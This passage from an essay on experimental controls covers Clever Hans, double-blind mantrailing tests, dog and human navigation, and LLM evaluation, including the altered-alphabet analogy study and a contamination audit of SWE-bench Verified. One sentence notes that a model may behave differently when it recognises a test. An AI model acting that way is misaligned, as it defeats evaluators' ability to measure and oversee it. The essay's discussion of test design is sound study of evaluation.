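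So Hans could see movements that a crowd of suspicious observers had missed. He responded to them from up to three and a half metres away and took about 0.3 seconds to react, much the same time as Pfungst. He also used different cues for different tasks. When he had to fetch a cloth of a particular colour, he walked in the direction the questioner was facing, and when he chose wrongly, he usually picked a cloth next to the right one. Sound did help him in this task. If the questioner called out as Hans reached for the wrong cloth, Hans moved on to the next, and it hardly mattered what the questioner said.

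The trials show that Hans did not count when he tapped. Pfungst went further and concluded that Hans could not count at all. But watching the questioner had earned Hans bread and carrots for years, so he would have had little reason to count even if he could. When the questioner did not know the answer, Hans could still see head movements, though they came at the wrong time, and when he wore the blinders he struggled to get the questioner back into view. Still, his behavior gave no reason to think he could count.

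### Dogs that trail people

Mantrailing dogs smell something a person has worn and then try to follow that person's trail. Police use them, and courts have had to decide how much weight to give their choices. A successful dog may have matched the scent, but its handler may also have guided it without meaning to, much as von Osten guided Hans.

In *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions*, Volmary (2026) tested 70 dogs and their handlers at four-way intersections on two disused military sites. In the main test, four people unfamiliar to the dog set off in different directions from the same point. The handler then drew one of five identical jars. Four jars each held a sock worn by one of the walkers, and the fifth held a sock from someone absent, in which case the dog should have followed nobody. Neither the handler nor anyone accompanying the team knew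 whose sock it was or which way that person had gone. The walkers ended up inside closed buildings so that the dogs could not smell them on the wind.

A dog that ignores the sock should be right 20% of the time. If it always follows a trail, it has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing correctly with four of the five jars, so it is right 4/5 × 1/4 = 1/5 of the time. If it never follows a trail, it is right only with the fifth jar, which is also 1/5 of the time.

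The dogs were right in 18% of 94 trials. In an easier test, only one person laid a trail, in one of four directions, and the dogs set off the right way in 28% of 72 trials, where chance is 25%. Volmary invited back 20 teams that had been right in the main test or had seemed close, and 3 of them succeeded the second time. None of the five teams she tested a third time succeeded. Any reliable dogs in the group should have kept succeeding.

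Volmary scored only the direction a dog settled on at the start, so her results show little about how well dogs stay on a trail once they have found it, though several followed one for a long way. Her results are also consistent with dogs being able to tell people apart by smell, as they do in laboratory studies she cites. Those dogs compared a few samples in fixed places, which is probably much easier than sorting out overlapping scents in the open. She attributes higher success rates in some field studies to shorter or fresher trails, a known starting direction, or incomplete blinding.

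In the easier test, there was only one fresh trail, so the dogs didn't have to tell people apart, yet they did no better than chance. Perhaps the scent at the intersections was too faint or confusing for them to choose any direction by smell. If so, the main test could not show whether they can match a scent to a person. Volmary thinks the tasks were not too hard, since the trails were only 15 to 30 minutes old and shorter than those in most certification tests, but that makes the failure on a single trail more surprising.

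Volmary suspects that the dogs normally rely on cues from their handlers and surroundings. Pfungst tested the equivalent idea about Hans by letting the questioner know the answer, and the horse began answering correctly again. Volmary did not run the matching trials, in which handlers know the right direction, so her experiment does not show that such cues produce the dogs' usual successes. Her advice that courts should not accept a dog's choice as stand-alone evidence seems right either way, because the people presenting the evidence should have to show that the dogs are reliable.

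### Arguments about the controls

Controls often lead to further arguments, as they did over whether infants prefer a helpful puppet. The researchers who reported the preference in 2007 had run some controls, including one that found no clear preference for upward over downward movement. But they had not controlled for the climbing puppet's bounce, which the 2012 study found could account for the infants' choices.

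The 2015 reply objected to that control. If the 2012 scenes also hid the climber's goal, they changed two things at once, and the infants could not recognise any helping and had only the bounce to go by. The large replication in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper, so the two sides may have spent years explaining a preference that was very weak or did not exist. A replication that large would have been more useful early in the debate.

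AI researchers have less incentive to argue like this. According to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the conferences where most AI work appears tend to look down on replications and follow-ups as "incremental" or lacking novelty. Mitchell adds that people who publish unflattering results get called AI sceptics or deniers, and are told that AI is improving too fast for the results to be worth publishing. Although rapid progress means an old failure shouldn't be treated as permanent, a flaw in a test still matters because developers may well use the same test on the next model.

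### Altered alphabets

Mitchell's work with Martha Lewis is a follow-up of this kind. A 2023 paper had reported that GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, beat or came close to people on four sets of analogy problems. One set used strings of letters. For example, if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? The intended answer is pqrt, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. But the alphabet appears very often in an LLM's training data, so the model might produce the right letters from familiarity without grasping the relation between the strings.

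Lewis and Mitchell kept the relation between the letter strings but changed the alphabet. In some problems they shuffled some of the letters, and in others they replaced letters with symbols such as % and &. Suppose the new alphabet begins e, b, c, d, a, f. If ebc changes to ebd, then bcd should change to bca, because a now comes after d. A solver that still uses the ordinary alphabet would answer bce.

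People did about as well with the new alphabets as with the usual one, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell also varied number puzzles and analogies between stories, and in most cases people's performance again dropped less than the models'. This is fairly good evidence that the models' original scores depended on familiar material, but weaker evidence that they could not reason by analogy, since a model might find the right rule and then make mistakes about the order of letters in an unfamiliar alphabet. Asking the model which letter comes after d in the new alphabet would help to show whether the analogy or the letter order caused the errors.

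The models in these experiments are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. A repeat of the test would also need new alphabets, because newer models may have seen the published ones in training.

### Test items seen in training

Unlike most animals in experiments, LLMs have often seen the answers beforehand, because developers train them on huge amounts of public text and code. Researchers call this contamination.

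OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is an audit of 500 programming tasks that the company put together in 2024. Each task comes from a real problem in a public Python project. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The project's own fix is public, so a model may have seen it in training.

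OpenAI first saw signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the original fix and could vary its approach over 15 turns. Where a model seemed to remember a lot, another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number.

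These results show that all three models had seen some of the material. They don't show how much this raised the models' scores, because OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model remembered, and a model that can recite a fix might also be able to work it out without having seen it. OpenAI says it found evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen.

The clearest evidence that a model used its memory comes from tasks with faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that o3, an older model, did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the original fix, such as the name of a function that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for. Even a good programmer would usually fail such tests without having seen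 the original fix. A model that remembered the fix could pass, so a pass is strong evidence of memory, though a model might occasionally guess the right name.

Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so the overall score could understate or overstate programming skill. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the same tasks "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

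The obvious control is to use tasks the model cannot have seen. OpenAI favours having experts write them privately. But a lower score on new tasks could also mean the new tasks are harder. Altering old tasks without making them harder, as Lewis and Mitchell tried to do with the alphabet, gives a fairer comparison. Testing people on both versions can show whether the difficulty stayed the same.

### Causes that nobody has thought of

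Controls rule out only the explanations that somebody has thought of. The 1904 commission relied on its circus manager to spot the signals that trainers use, and he saw none. Stumpf writes in his introduction to Pfungst's book that he had suspected some sort of whispering through the nose. He had not expected the signal to be a movement, because he could not believe that a horse would see a movement that the circus manager had missed.

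Researchers can reduce this problem by excluding a whole class of causes at once. A questioner who did not know the answer could not reveal it to Hans through movements, whispers, smells or any other cue. It makes sense to start with a broad control like this and then use narrower ones to find the particular cue. But researchers still have to think of the class. Keeping the answer from the questioner did not rule out cues from the horse's keeper, who could still have known it, and writing new test items does not help with a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

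## How dogs and people find their way

A hunting dog and its owner can both get back to the car after an hour in the forest, and people generally assume that they do it differently. The dog can smell much that its owner can't. Whether it also navigates by a different procedure is a separate question that needs a different test, though people often treat differences in the senses as evidence of a difference in procedure.

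### Reading a trail

A dog that comes across the middle of someone's trail has to work out which way the person was walking. In *Behaviour of dogs during olfactory tracking*, Thesen and colleagues (1993) filmed four trained German shepherds doing this on an airfield near Oslo. Someone walked across a painted grid while the dog and its handler were elsewhere. The handler then sent the dog straight ahead to meet the trail at a right angle, and a microphone above its nose recorded its sniffs. There were 10 tests on grass, with trails 20 minutes old, and 10 on concrete, with trails 3 minutes old. The dogs ended up following the trail in the right direction in all 20 tests, and the chance of doing that by guessing is about one in a million.

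When a dog reached the trail, it slowed to about half its speed, sniffed two to five footprints in three to five seconds, and then sped up again. Sometimes it set off the wrong way, then abruptly turned back. Habit seems to have influenced the first turn, because dogs that had already done a test that day usually first turned the way that had last earned them a reward.

Thesen and colleagues assume that the dogs compared the strength of the scent from one footprint to the next, since a fresher print should smell stronger. If so, the dogs noticed a very small difference. The person took about one step a second, so neighbouring footprints on the grass differed in age by about 1 second when they were 20 minutes old.

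The Oslo tests could not confirm this assumption, but a later experiment came close to doing so. Hepper and Wells (2005), in *How many footsteps do dogs need to determine the direction of an odour trail?*, had someone walk over 21 carpet squares, leaving one footprint on each. Six dogs could tell the direction of this trail, but not after the experimenters shuffled the squares. Every footprint was still there, so the dogs must have needed the prints in order. If the shuffled squares still faced the same way, the result also rules out the explanation that the dogs only compared the heel of a print with the toe.

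The dogs also failed to tell which way a trail ran when the experimenters removed the person's odour and left only the disturbed ground. They succeeded with five footsteps but not with three, and Hepper and Wells calculated that the scent takes one to two seconds to change enough for a dog to notice. So the dogs do seem to compare successive footprints. It is less certain which property of the scent they compare, because its mix of chemicals may change with age as well as its strength.

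These dogs had a clean trail and had already shown that they could do the task. In Volmary's double-blind field tests, mantrailing dogs chose their starting direction no better than chance.

### Does the dog expect someone?

A dog on a trail might only be following an attractive smell, or it might expect to find a particular person at the end. Bräuer and Blasi (2021) tried to find out which in *Dogs display owner-specific expectations based on olfaction*. They tested 54 dogs, each with two people it was close to. One of the two people walked through two rooms and sat down in a third, about 18 metres from the dog's starting point. In the control condition, the dog found that person in the chair. In the surprise condition, the second person had come in through another entrance and taken the first person's place.

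The researchers combined several behaviours, such as sniffing, touching the person, jumping up and leaving the room again, into one index of excitement. This index was higher in the surprise condition, and chance would produce a difference that large only about 1.5% of the time. But the dog's sex and whether it had rained affected the index at least as much as the swap did. The people in the chair also knew whether they had replaced someone, so they might have greeted the dog differently. Bräuer and Blasi found no effect of how much the owners touched or talked to their dogs, though they accept that emotional cues in the owners' voices could have mattered.

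The dogs may also have been reacting to the smell of the room. In the surprise condition, the first person had sat there until shortly before the dog arrived, so the room smelled of someone familiar who was no longer there. That might make a dog search even if it hadn't expected anyone in particular while following the trail. A third condition could test this. The second person would lay the trail and end up in the chair, but the first would also have spent ten minutes in the room, coming and going by the other entrance. If the dogs were just as excited then, the smell of the room would probably explain the result. Until someone runs that control, the experiment is only modest evidence that dogs expect a particular person.

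### Human noses

People find their way mainly by sight, and their noses are much less well equipped than dogs' noses. According to *Canine Olfaction* (Kokocińska-Kusiak, Woszczyło and colleagues, 2021), more than half of the human genes for smell receptors no longer work, compared with about a fifth of a dog's. When a dog sniffs, about an eighth of the air goes straight to the smell receptors. Odour molecules collect there, and breathing out does not flush them away.

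People can follow a scent trail. Porter, Craven and colleagues (2007), in *Mechanisms of scent-tracking in humans*, laid 10 metres of chocolate essential oil across a grass field, with a bend in the middle. They asked 32 people to follow it in blindfolds, earplugs and thick gloves, and 21 got to the end. Swaminathan, in *Make Room for Bomb-Sniffing Humans*, reports that four others doubled their speed after practising over two weeks. They also zigzagged less and sniffed faster, though still much more slowly than dogs do.

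Møller and Köster (2023) conclude in *Why human olfaction should not be modeled on theories and tasks of vision* that smell does not help people find their way outdoors. They point out that the participants had 10 minutes and three attempts to cover a distance that would take about 5 seconds by sight. Outdoors, the wind also scatters smells, and a person's nose is usually well over a metre above the ground.

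Møller and Köster are probably right about how people ordinarily behave, but Porter and colleagues were testing what people can do, and people tend to be slow at things they have never tried. Smell can also help people navigate without following a trail. *Memory effects of visual and olfactory landmark information in human wayfinding* describes an earlier experiment in which people used odours to find their way significantly better than chance. Møller and Köster accept that smells can roughly mark a place where the air is still, such as inside a home for the elderly.

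A person's nostrils draw in air from two regions about 3.5 centimetres apart, so people in the chocolate experiment could have followed the trail by comparing the smell in each nostril within a sniff. They could also have compared one sniff with the next as they moved. When the team taped one nostril shut, accuracy fell from 66% to 36%, according to The Psychologist. Tape also lets in less air, so the team tried a device that fed the same air to both nostrils, and people again did worse. Comparing nostrils therefore helps, but people must also have used another method, since they sometimes succeeded with one nostril.

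Dogs also take a separate sample of air with each nostril, so a dog and a person may well follow a trail by rather similar procedures. There is good evidence that their senses of smell differ greatly, but it gives little reason to expect their procedures to differ.

### The north-south run

The hunting dogs in the Czech forests may have a sense that people lack. Benediktová and colleagues followed 27 dogs of ten breeds and let them chase game until they chose to come back. Each owner hid near the spot where the dog had set off. When a dog returned by a new route, it usually began with a straight run of about 20 metres along the north-south axis, whichever direction the owner was in.

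The paper's published counts add up to more than the 622 trials in the study. It reports 399 returns along the outbound track and 223 by a new route, which already total 622, and then another 50 that mixed the two, which brings the total to 672. The paper's percentages, 59.4% for the outbound track and 33.2% for new routes, are based on that larger total. The team split each mixed return into two tracks for some measurements, so perhaps those returns were counted twice. With 622 as the total, the figures would be 64% and 36%, so new routes make up about a third either way.

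Of the 223 returns by a new route, 170 began north-south, according to a news report in *Science* that the blog TYWKIWDBI quotes in *Dogs may navigate using earth's magnetic field* (2020). The researchers counted any direction within 45 degrees of north or south, which covers half the circle, so random directions would have given about 112. Bias in the measurements would be hard to defend as an explanation, because the people who picked out the turning points did not know the compass directions, and those who measured the directions did not know which kind of return each was.

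A dog at the turning point could smell its owner only if the wind was blowing from the owner towards it. The wind analysis covers 251 returns (again more than 223), and on 55 of them there was no wind. On the other 196, the wind blew from owner to dog, within 22.5 degrees either way, only 24 times. That range is an eighth of the circle, so a wind unrelated to the owner's position would fall within it about 24 or 25 times. The dogs were evidently not taking new routes only when they could smell the owner, and most of the returns must have started in some other way.

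This evidence is limited because the wind the owners recorded may have differed from the wind among trees a kilometre away. A dog could also have navigated by some other means at first and picked up its owner's scent only near the end.

### How strong is the magnetic explanation?

Benediktová and colleagues argue for a magnetic compass mainly by ruling out other cues. The runs were unrelated to the sun's position. Tall dogs, which should see further through undergrowth, were no more likely than short ones to run north-south. Dogs on their first visit to a site ran in the same directions as dogs that knew it.

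Wind seems to remain another possible explanation for the north-south runs. Animals searching for a scent often move across the wind, and in the Czech Republic the wind blows mostly from the west, so a dog searching for any familiar scent would tend to run north or south. The paper's wind analysis does not test this idea, because it compares the wind with the direction of the owner, not with the direction of the run. The 55 windless returns might test it, since the wind can't be the reason if the dogs still ran north-south on those.

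The other evidence is correlational. Dogs that began with a north-south run came home more directly than those that began with an east-west run. The run may have helped them, but a dog that already knew where it was might both start differently and take a straighter route.

The journal's reviewers agreed that Benediktová and colleagues had done the observations well. They asked how the result would change if the turning point and the run were defined differently. The researchers had counted a run as over when the dog turned by more than 20 degrees. They explained their definitions in more detail but thought a formal analysis could mislead. The reviewers also saw no evidence that the run lines up a cognitive map with the compass. The researchers agreed that this idea was very speculative and cut two paragraphs about it, but the proposal is still in the published abstract.

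The final paper also suggests that the run corrects a path integration system, which is plausible. If a dog's sense of direction is off by 10 degrees when it heads back from a kilometre away, it will miss its owner by about 170 metres. Small errors add up with every turn on the way out, and a compass would give the dog a fixed direction to check against.

An experimenter could test the compass directly by changing the magnetic field around the dog. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Did Lassie Find Timmy All Those Times*, the team planned to put magnets on the dogs' collars. Comparison dogs should wear brass weights of the same size, in case the extra weight bothers the dogs. If dogs use a magnetic compass, the magnets should scatter the north-south runs and make the returns less direct. Rotating the field by 90 degrees with a small coil would be a better test, because dogs using a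 magnetic compass should then run east-west, which discomfort alone would give them no reason to do.

*Turning preference in dogs* reports an experiment that did manipulate the magnetic field, though indoors. Dogs chose between two identical dishes of treats in a room fitted with magnetic coils. A person in a separate control room switched the field on a random schedule, and nobody else knew where magnetic north was. The paper's subtitle gives the result as "North attracts while south repels". This design provides better evidence for a magnetic sense than any of the forest results, but a preference for the northern dish doesn't show that dogs use a magnetic compass to get home.

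Other follow-ups have measured which way dogs face. Benediktová, Iakovlenko and colleagues (2025), in *Solitary working hunting dogs show a higher tendency for magnetic alignment*, found that hunting dogs that work alone line up with Earth's magnetic field more than others do. Iakovenko, Benediktová and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of High-Voltage Power Lines on Magnetic Orientation of Domestic Dogs*, analysed over 24,000 measurements of dogs relieving themselves, which dogs reportedly do along the north-south axis. The dogs lined up more consistently under power lines than in open fields, although the researchers had expected the lines' alternating field to disrupt the alignment. The alignment was very weak in both places. On a scale from 0 for random directions to 1 for perfect agreement, it scored 0.06 in open fields and 0.12 under the lines.

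Iakovenko and colleagues suggest that magnetic and other cues interact in complex ways, which may be true but would have fitted almost any result. The dogs may have lined themselves up with the visible wires or pylons, and the team had no lines without current for comparison. Two independent studies in urban dog parks had contradicted the original finding. The team blames crowded parks and untrained observers, but an independent study in open fields would be more convincing. Live Science's *Dogs may sense Earth's magnetic field and use it like a compass* reports that Kathleen Cullen, a neuroscientist outside the project, wanted the homing study replicated too.

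If the collar magnets did throw the dogs off course, that would show that the dogs navigate using a magnetic sense, which people do not appear to use. It would not show whether the dogs follow a cognitive map or add up their own movements, because a compass is equally useful for both.

### Displacement, shortcuts and detours

To distinguish procedures, experimenters change the journey and leave the senses alone. In a displacement test, they carry the subject to a new place before it sets off. In a shortcut test, they give it the chance to leave a known route for a more direct one, and in a detour test they block the known route. The main candidates predict roughly the following:

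| Procedure | Displacement | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a learned route | Lost, unless it comes across the route | Stays on the route | Lost beyond the obstacle |
| Path integration | Travels the old distance in the old direction and misses home | Takes it | Goes round, then heads for home |
| Heading for a familiar landmark | Gets home if it can detect the landmark | Takes it if it can detect the landmark | Goes round if it can still detect the landmark |
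| Cognitive map | Gets home once it recognises the place | Takes it | Picks another known way, even one that first leads away from home |

Displacing the subject is the best test for path integration, provided it cannot keep track of its movements while being carried. Desert ants give the clearest results. An ant that has found food normally runs straight home. If someone moves it sideways first, it runs parallel to its original route home, then searches where the nest would be if it had not been moved.

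Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, tested how ants measure distance. Ants walked 10 metres along a channel from their nest to some food. The experimenters then glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts, cut other ants' legs down to stumps, and put both groups, along with unaltered ants, in a second channel to run home. Unaltered ants began searching for the nest after about 10 metres, ants on stilts after about 15, and ants on stumps after less than 6. When the altered ants later walked to the food and back on their new legs, both groups judged the distance about right.

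The ants seem to keep something like a count of their steps, because an ant that measured distance by the ground passing beneath its eyes should have stopped near the right place whatever the length of its legs. Testing only whether ants get home could not have distinguished the two methods, since both normally work.

People can also do path integration. Loomis, Klatzky and colleagues (1993), in *Nonvisual navigation by blind and sighted*, led blind and blindfolded people along two sides of a triangle and asked them to walk straight back to the start, which they could do approximately, with considerable errors. People blind from birth did about as well as blindfolded sighted people, so a lifetime without sight doesn't seem to have given them a very different procedure. Gaunet and Besse (2019), in *Guide dogs' navigation after a single journey*, cite earlier evidence of path integration in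 dogs.

Conversely, researchers can have a good idea of the procedure an animal uses but not of the sense behind it. *Short-range homing in camels* describes displaced camels that could have calculated their way home from a record of distance and direction. They could have got the direction from their own movements, lights, the stars, the moon or the magnetic field.

### The dispute about cognitive maps

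For decades, researchers took new shortcuts as the main sign of a cognitive map. Bennett (1996), in *Do animals have cognitive maps?*, argued that such shortcuts had three simpler explanations. The animal may have used path integration. It may have recognized a familiar landmark from a new angle and headed for it. Or the shortcut may not have been new, because the animal had taken it before without being observed. Bennett found no animal for which the evidence excluded all three.

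The hunting dogs do not pass Bennett's test either. They had run out there themselves, so they could have used path integration to get back. Some also knew the forest. A route counted as "new" if it was more than 30 metres from the outbound track of the same trip, so a dog could have used it on an earlier walk. Benediktová and colleagues mention an older study that would be stronger evidence, in which 26 dogs got home, often by new routes, after someone had taken them away without letting them see the route. That study would be worth repeating with GPS collars and dogs whose earlier walks are on record.

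Displacing an animal can also make path integration give the wrong answer, so a successful shortcut has to come from something else. Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014) tried this with honeybees in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*. A bee uses the sun as a compass and needs an internal clock to allow for the sun's movement. If the clock is three hours slow, the bee's directions will be wrong by roughly 45 degrees. The experimenters caught bees leaving a feeder for the hive, slowed their clocks with a general anaesthetic, and released them somewhere else.

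The bees first flew off as if they were still at the feeder, in a direction shifted by the clock error, as path integration predicts. When they did not find the hive there, they turned and flew home about as quickly and directly as bees whose clocks were right. Cheeseman and colleagues reasoned that the bees must have known where landmarks lay relative to one another, because the slow clock would also have spoiled memories such as "from this tree, fly 30 degrees left of the sun".

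Cheung and colleagues (2014) replied in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* that a bee could remember how the skyline looks from around the hive and fly in whichever direction makes its current view more like the remembered one. This method doesn't use the sun as a compass, so a slow clock would not affect it, and it doesn't require a record of how places are arranged. Cheeseman and colleagues answered that a map was still the best interpretation.

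Cheung and colleagues seem right that "proves" is too strong. The experiment is good evidence against sun-based memories of landmarks, but the bees would be expected to get home whether they used a map or matched the skyline. Changing the skyline, or releasing bees where following it would lead them away from the hive, would distinguish between these explanations better than more flights of the same kind.

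### Guide dogs in a new neighbourhood

Gaunet and Besse brought shortcuts and detours to dogs in a French residential area. They tested 23 guide dogs, which had learned to find a parked van on command. A handler walked each dog along an unfamiliar route once. About seven minutes later, the dog had to lead the handler, now in a blindfold, to the van. Each dog did four tasks on four different routes:

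| Task | Length of the learned route | Dogs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the route | 298 m | 30% |
| Walk the route back to the start | 382 m | 43% |
| Reach the end, with a shortcut available | 258 m | 80% |
| Reach the end after tape blocked the route | 172 m | 87% |

The shortcut task counted a dog as successful even if it ignored the shortcut and stayed on the learned route. The results therefore don't show that the dogs were bad at remembering a route but good at working out a new one, a pattern that would favour a map or path integration. The 80% figure is also odd, since no whole number of dogs out of 23 comes to 80%, so some dogs may be missing from that task.

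The two tasks with high success rates also had the shortest routes. Gaunet and Besse report that errors increased with route length, so length may explain much of the difference between the tasks. Separating the effects of task and length would require testing each task on short and long routes, with different dogs doing different combinations.

The dogs may have used path integration to manage the detours, since they had walked the whole route themselves. The handler may also have guided them. She was blindfolded, but she knew the way because she had led the dogs along the route beforehand. The researcher walking behind had a map. These two people may not have helped the dogs, but using a handler who had never seen the route would have removed the doubt. The result is still interesting because the detour first took the dog further from the van, which a dog that simply heads for its goal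 would resist.

### Can we separate the procedure from the body?

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject the division between senses and procedure. They hold that sensing and moving are part of cognition, and that there is no separate procedure in the head that receives information from the senses. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that a robot can often use the world itself as its model, instead of an inner one, by looking again whenever it needs information.

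Scent tracking fits this view well. When a dog is deciding on the direction of a trail, it slows down and holds its nose about a centimetre above the concrete. Kokocińska-Kusiak and colleagues distinguish smelling, which happens passively with breathing, from sniffing, which takes effort and which they call a cognitive behaviour. The dog compares footprints by walking from one to the next, so describing its procedure only as "compare the scents" leaves out most of what it does.

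This is a good reason to include movements in the description of a procedure, but it doesn't rule out studying the procedure separately from the senses and the body. The ants on stilts misjudged distance because their legs had changed but their way of measuring distance had not. The device that gave both nostrils the same air changed what people could compare, but they still had to crawl and sniff along the trail. In both experiments, the researchers changed one part of the system and saw what happened to the rest. If sensing, moving and deciding were too closely linked to separate, such changes should have had no predictable effect.

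The objection is stronger if we ask whether a person with a dog's nose would navigate like a dog. Such a person would probably start to move differently and might stop trying to remember landmarks. A difference in senses can lead to a difference in procedure over time, though it is not evidence of one by itself.

### A network trained on taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, gave similar tests to neural networks, which have no bodies to complicate the results. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan, with start and end points taken from real taxi trips. When given new pairs of places, the networks produced directions that nearly always led to the destination, and nearly every turn was legal.

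A network could pass this success test without a coherent map, so the team compared routes that end at the same intersection. If two such routes also have the same destination, the possible ways to continue must be the same. Moore used the same idea when he grouped internal states that no sequence of inputs could tell apart. The networks often treated such routes differently, and sometimes failed to distinguish routes that ended in different places.

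The team also drew the street map that a network's directions implied. It contained streets that do not exist, some at impossible angles or passing over other streets. To test whether a network with a good map could produce these streets through occasional mistakes, the team added random errors to directions from the real map and reconstructed the streets from those. The result looked much more like Manhattan, which suggests that occasional mistakes alone do not explain the nonexistent streets.

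The experimenters then tested the network with detours. At each turn, there was a small chance that they would replace the network's choice with another legal turn, and it had to carry on from there. When that chance was 1% per turn, the success rate of a network trained on the shortest routes fell from about 99% to about two-thirds. About a third of 40-turn trips would include at least one detour, so the network was probably failing almost every time it had to leave its intended route.

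Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models is consistent with this, because it applies to agents that do well at a wide range of goals, and a network that gets lost after one unexpected turn is not such an agent. The network may have learned many local regularities about which turns tend to follow which, and these would work well on trips like those in its training data.

A network trained on random routes through the streets handled detours far better than those trained only on efficient routes, presumably because it had seen many more ways to reach each intersection. Gaunet and Besse found something similar in guide dogs. Dogs that regularly went on new journeys were better at walking a route back to the start. The similarity is only suggestive, because there were few dogs and their owners differed in other ways.

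These networks were small and learned only routes, so their failures are weak evidence of how well current LLMs can navigate. But the same gap between good predictions and a coherent model has appeared elsewhere. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that accurately predicted the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. Its answers implied an incorrect law of gravity, which changed depending on the set of solar systems they used.

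## What errors and failures reveal

Vafa, Chen and colleagues learned more about their taxi network from its mistakes than from its successes. Many procedures could direct a driver across Manhattan on an ordinary trip, but far fewer would fail after a single detour. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) recommend that researchers look for such distinctive failures deliberately. In signature testing, researchers work out which errors, limits and biases each candidate mechanism should produce, then design a test on which those predictions differ.

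Taylor (2015) complained in *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence* that a century of success tests had produced much debate but little progress. A single pass-or-fail test has two possible outcomes, while ten items of varying difficulty can produce 1,024 (2^10) patterns of right and wrong answers. A specific hypothesis makes most of those patterns very unlikely, so finding one it predicts can give a large likelihood ratio in its favor, as long as rival hypotheses predict something else.

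### Estimating and counting

Suppose an animal sees two piles of food and usually takes the larger one. It might count the pieces or make a rough estimate of each pile. Both methods work when one pile has 4 pieces and the other has 8.

Now suppose that the estimates vary from one look to the next, and that they vary more for larger piles. An estimate of n pieces has a normal distribution with mean n and standard deviation wn, where w measures how imprecise the animal is. For piles of n₁ and n₂ pieces, the difference between the two estimates has mean n₂ − n₁ and standard deviation w√(n₁² + n₂²). Dividing both by n₁ leaves only the ratio r = n₂/n₁, so the probability of choosing the larger pile is

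P(correct) = Φ[ (r − 1) / (w√(1 + r²)) ]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With w = 0.25, this gives:

| Piles | Difference | Ratio | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 4 | 2.00 | 96% |
| 8 and 16 | 8 | 2.00 | 96% |
| 12 and 16 | 4 | 1.33 | 79% |
| 16 and 20 | 4 | 1.25 | 73% |

Telling 4 from 8 is as easy as telling 8 from 16, and much easier than telling 12 from 16, even though 12 and 16 also differ by 4.

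Exact counting does not predict this. A perfect counter gets every pair right. If a counter has a small, fixed chance of skipping each piece, the spread of its errors grows only with the square root of the number. It should therefore find 8 against 16 easier than 4 against 8, because the gap between the piles is twice as large but the spread is only about 1.4 times as large.

In a study published in 1983, Warren Meck and Russell Church trained rats to press one lever after 2 bursts of noise and another after 8, then tested them with numbers of bursts in between. At 4 bursts, the rats chose the two levers about equally often. Four is the midpoint by ratio, since it is twice 2 and half of 8, whereas the midpoint by subtraction is 5. In training, the 2-burst sequences had lasted 2 seconds and the 8-burst sequences 8 seconds, so the rats might have been timing the noise. To control for this,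 Meck and Church made every sequence in the number test last 4 seconds, which should not have favoured either lever.

The switch at 4 is not conclusive, because a rat that counted exactly might still have divided the range by ratio. The spread of errors is better evidence. John Platt and David Johnson reported in 1971 that when rats had to press a lever a set number of times before going to a feeder, the spread in the number of presses grew roughly in proportion to the target.

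Sara Cordes and colleagues found both signatures in people in 2001. Participants pressed a key a given number of times, either counting aloud or saying "the" with every press, which makes counting very hard. When they said "the", the spread in their number of presses grew in proportion to the target, as it had in the rats. When they counted, it grew more slowly, roughly with the square root of the target. This difference might not have shown up in a test that counted any answer within a generous margin as a success, because people came fairly close to the target both ways.

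More than one mechanism could produce the proportional pattern. An animal could represent numbers on an even scale with more noise for larger ones, as in the calculation above, or on a logarithmic scale with the same noise everywhere. On a logarithmic scale, 4 and 8 are as far apart as 8 and 16, so accuracy again depends only on the ratio. Razavi, in *Old ideas, new twist*, doubts that signature testing can overcome the stronger version of the many-to-one problem, and that other researchers had overlooked the problem. Both doubts seem fair. No signature could separate two behaviourally equivalent systems, and psychologists were using response times as signatures long before anyone used the term this way. Signatures can still eliminate many of the candidates that researchers take seriously.

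A study of New Caledonian crows illustrates how far errors can narrow down the explanations for a behavior. The crows had to make a platform inside a tube collapse to get food, and some spontaneously dropped objects onto it. A crow that understood the need for force should have preferred heavy objects. *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?* reports that the crows did not attend to weight, which counts against that kind of understanding, but it lists three explanations that remain. A crow may have been using the object to extend its reach, and dropped it when it proved too short. It may have learned that contact with the platform goes with food, and extended this from its beak to other objects. Or it may have understood that contact makes the platform collapse.

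### Do two systems make the same mistakes?

Signature testing needs a theory of what each candidate mechanism would get wrong. Researchers without such a theory can still check whether two systems fail on the same items. Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure of this, called error consistency, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

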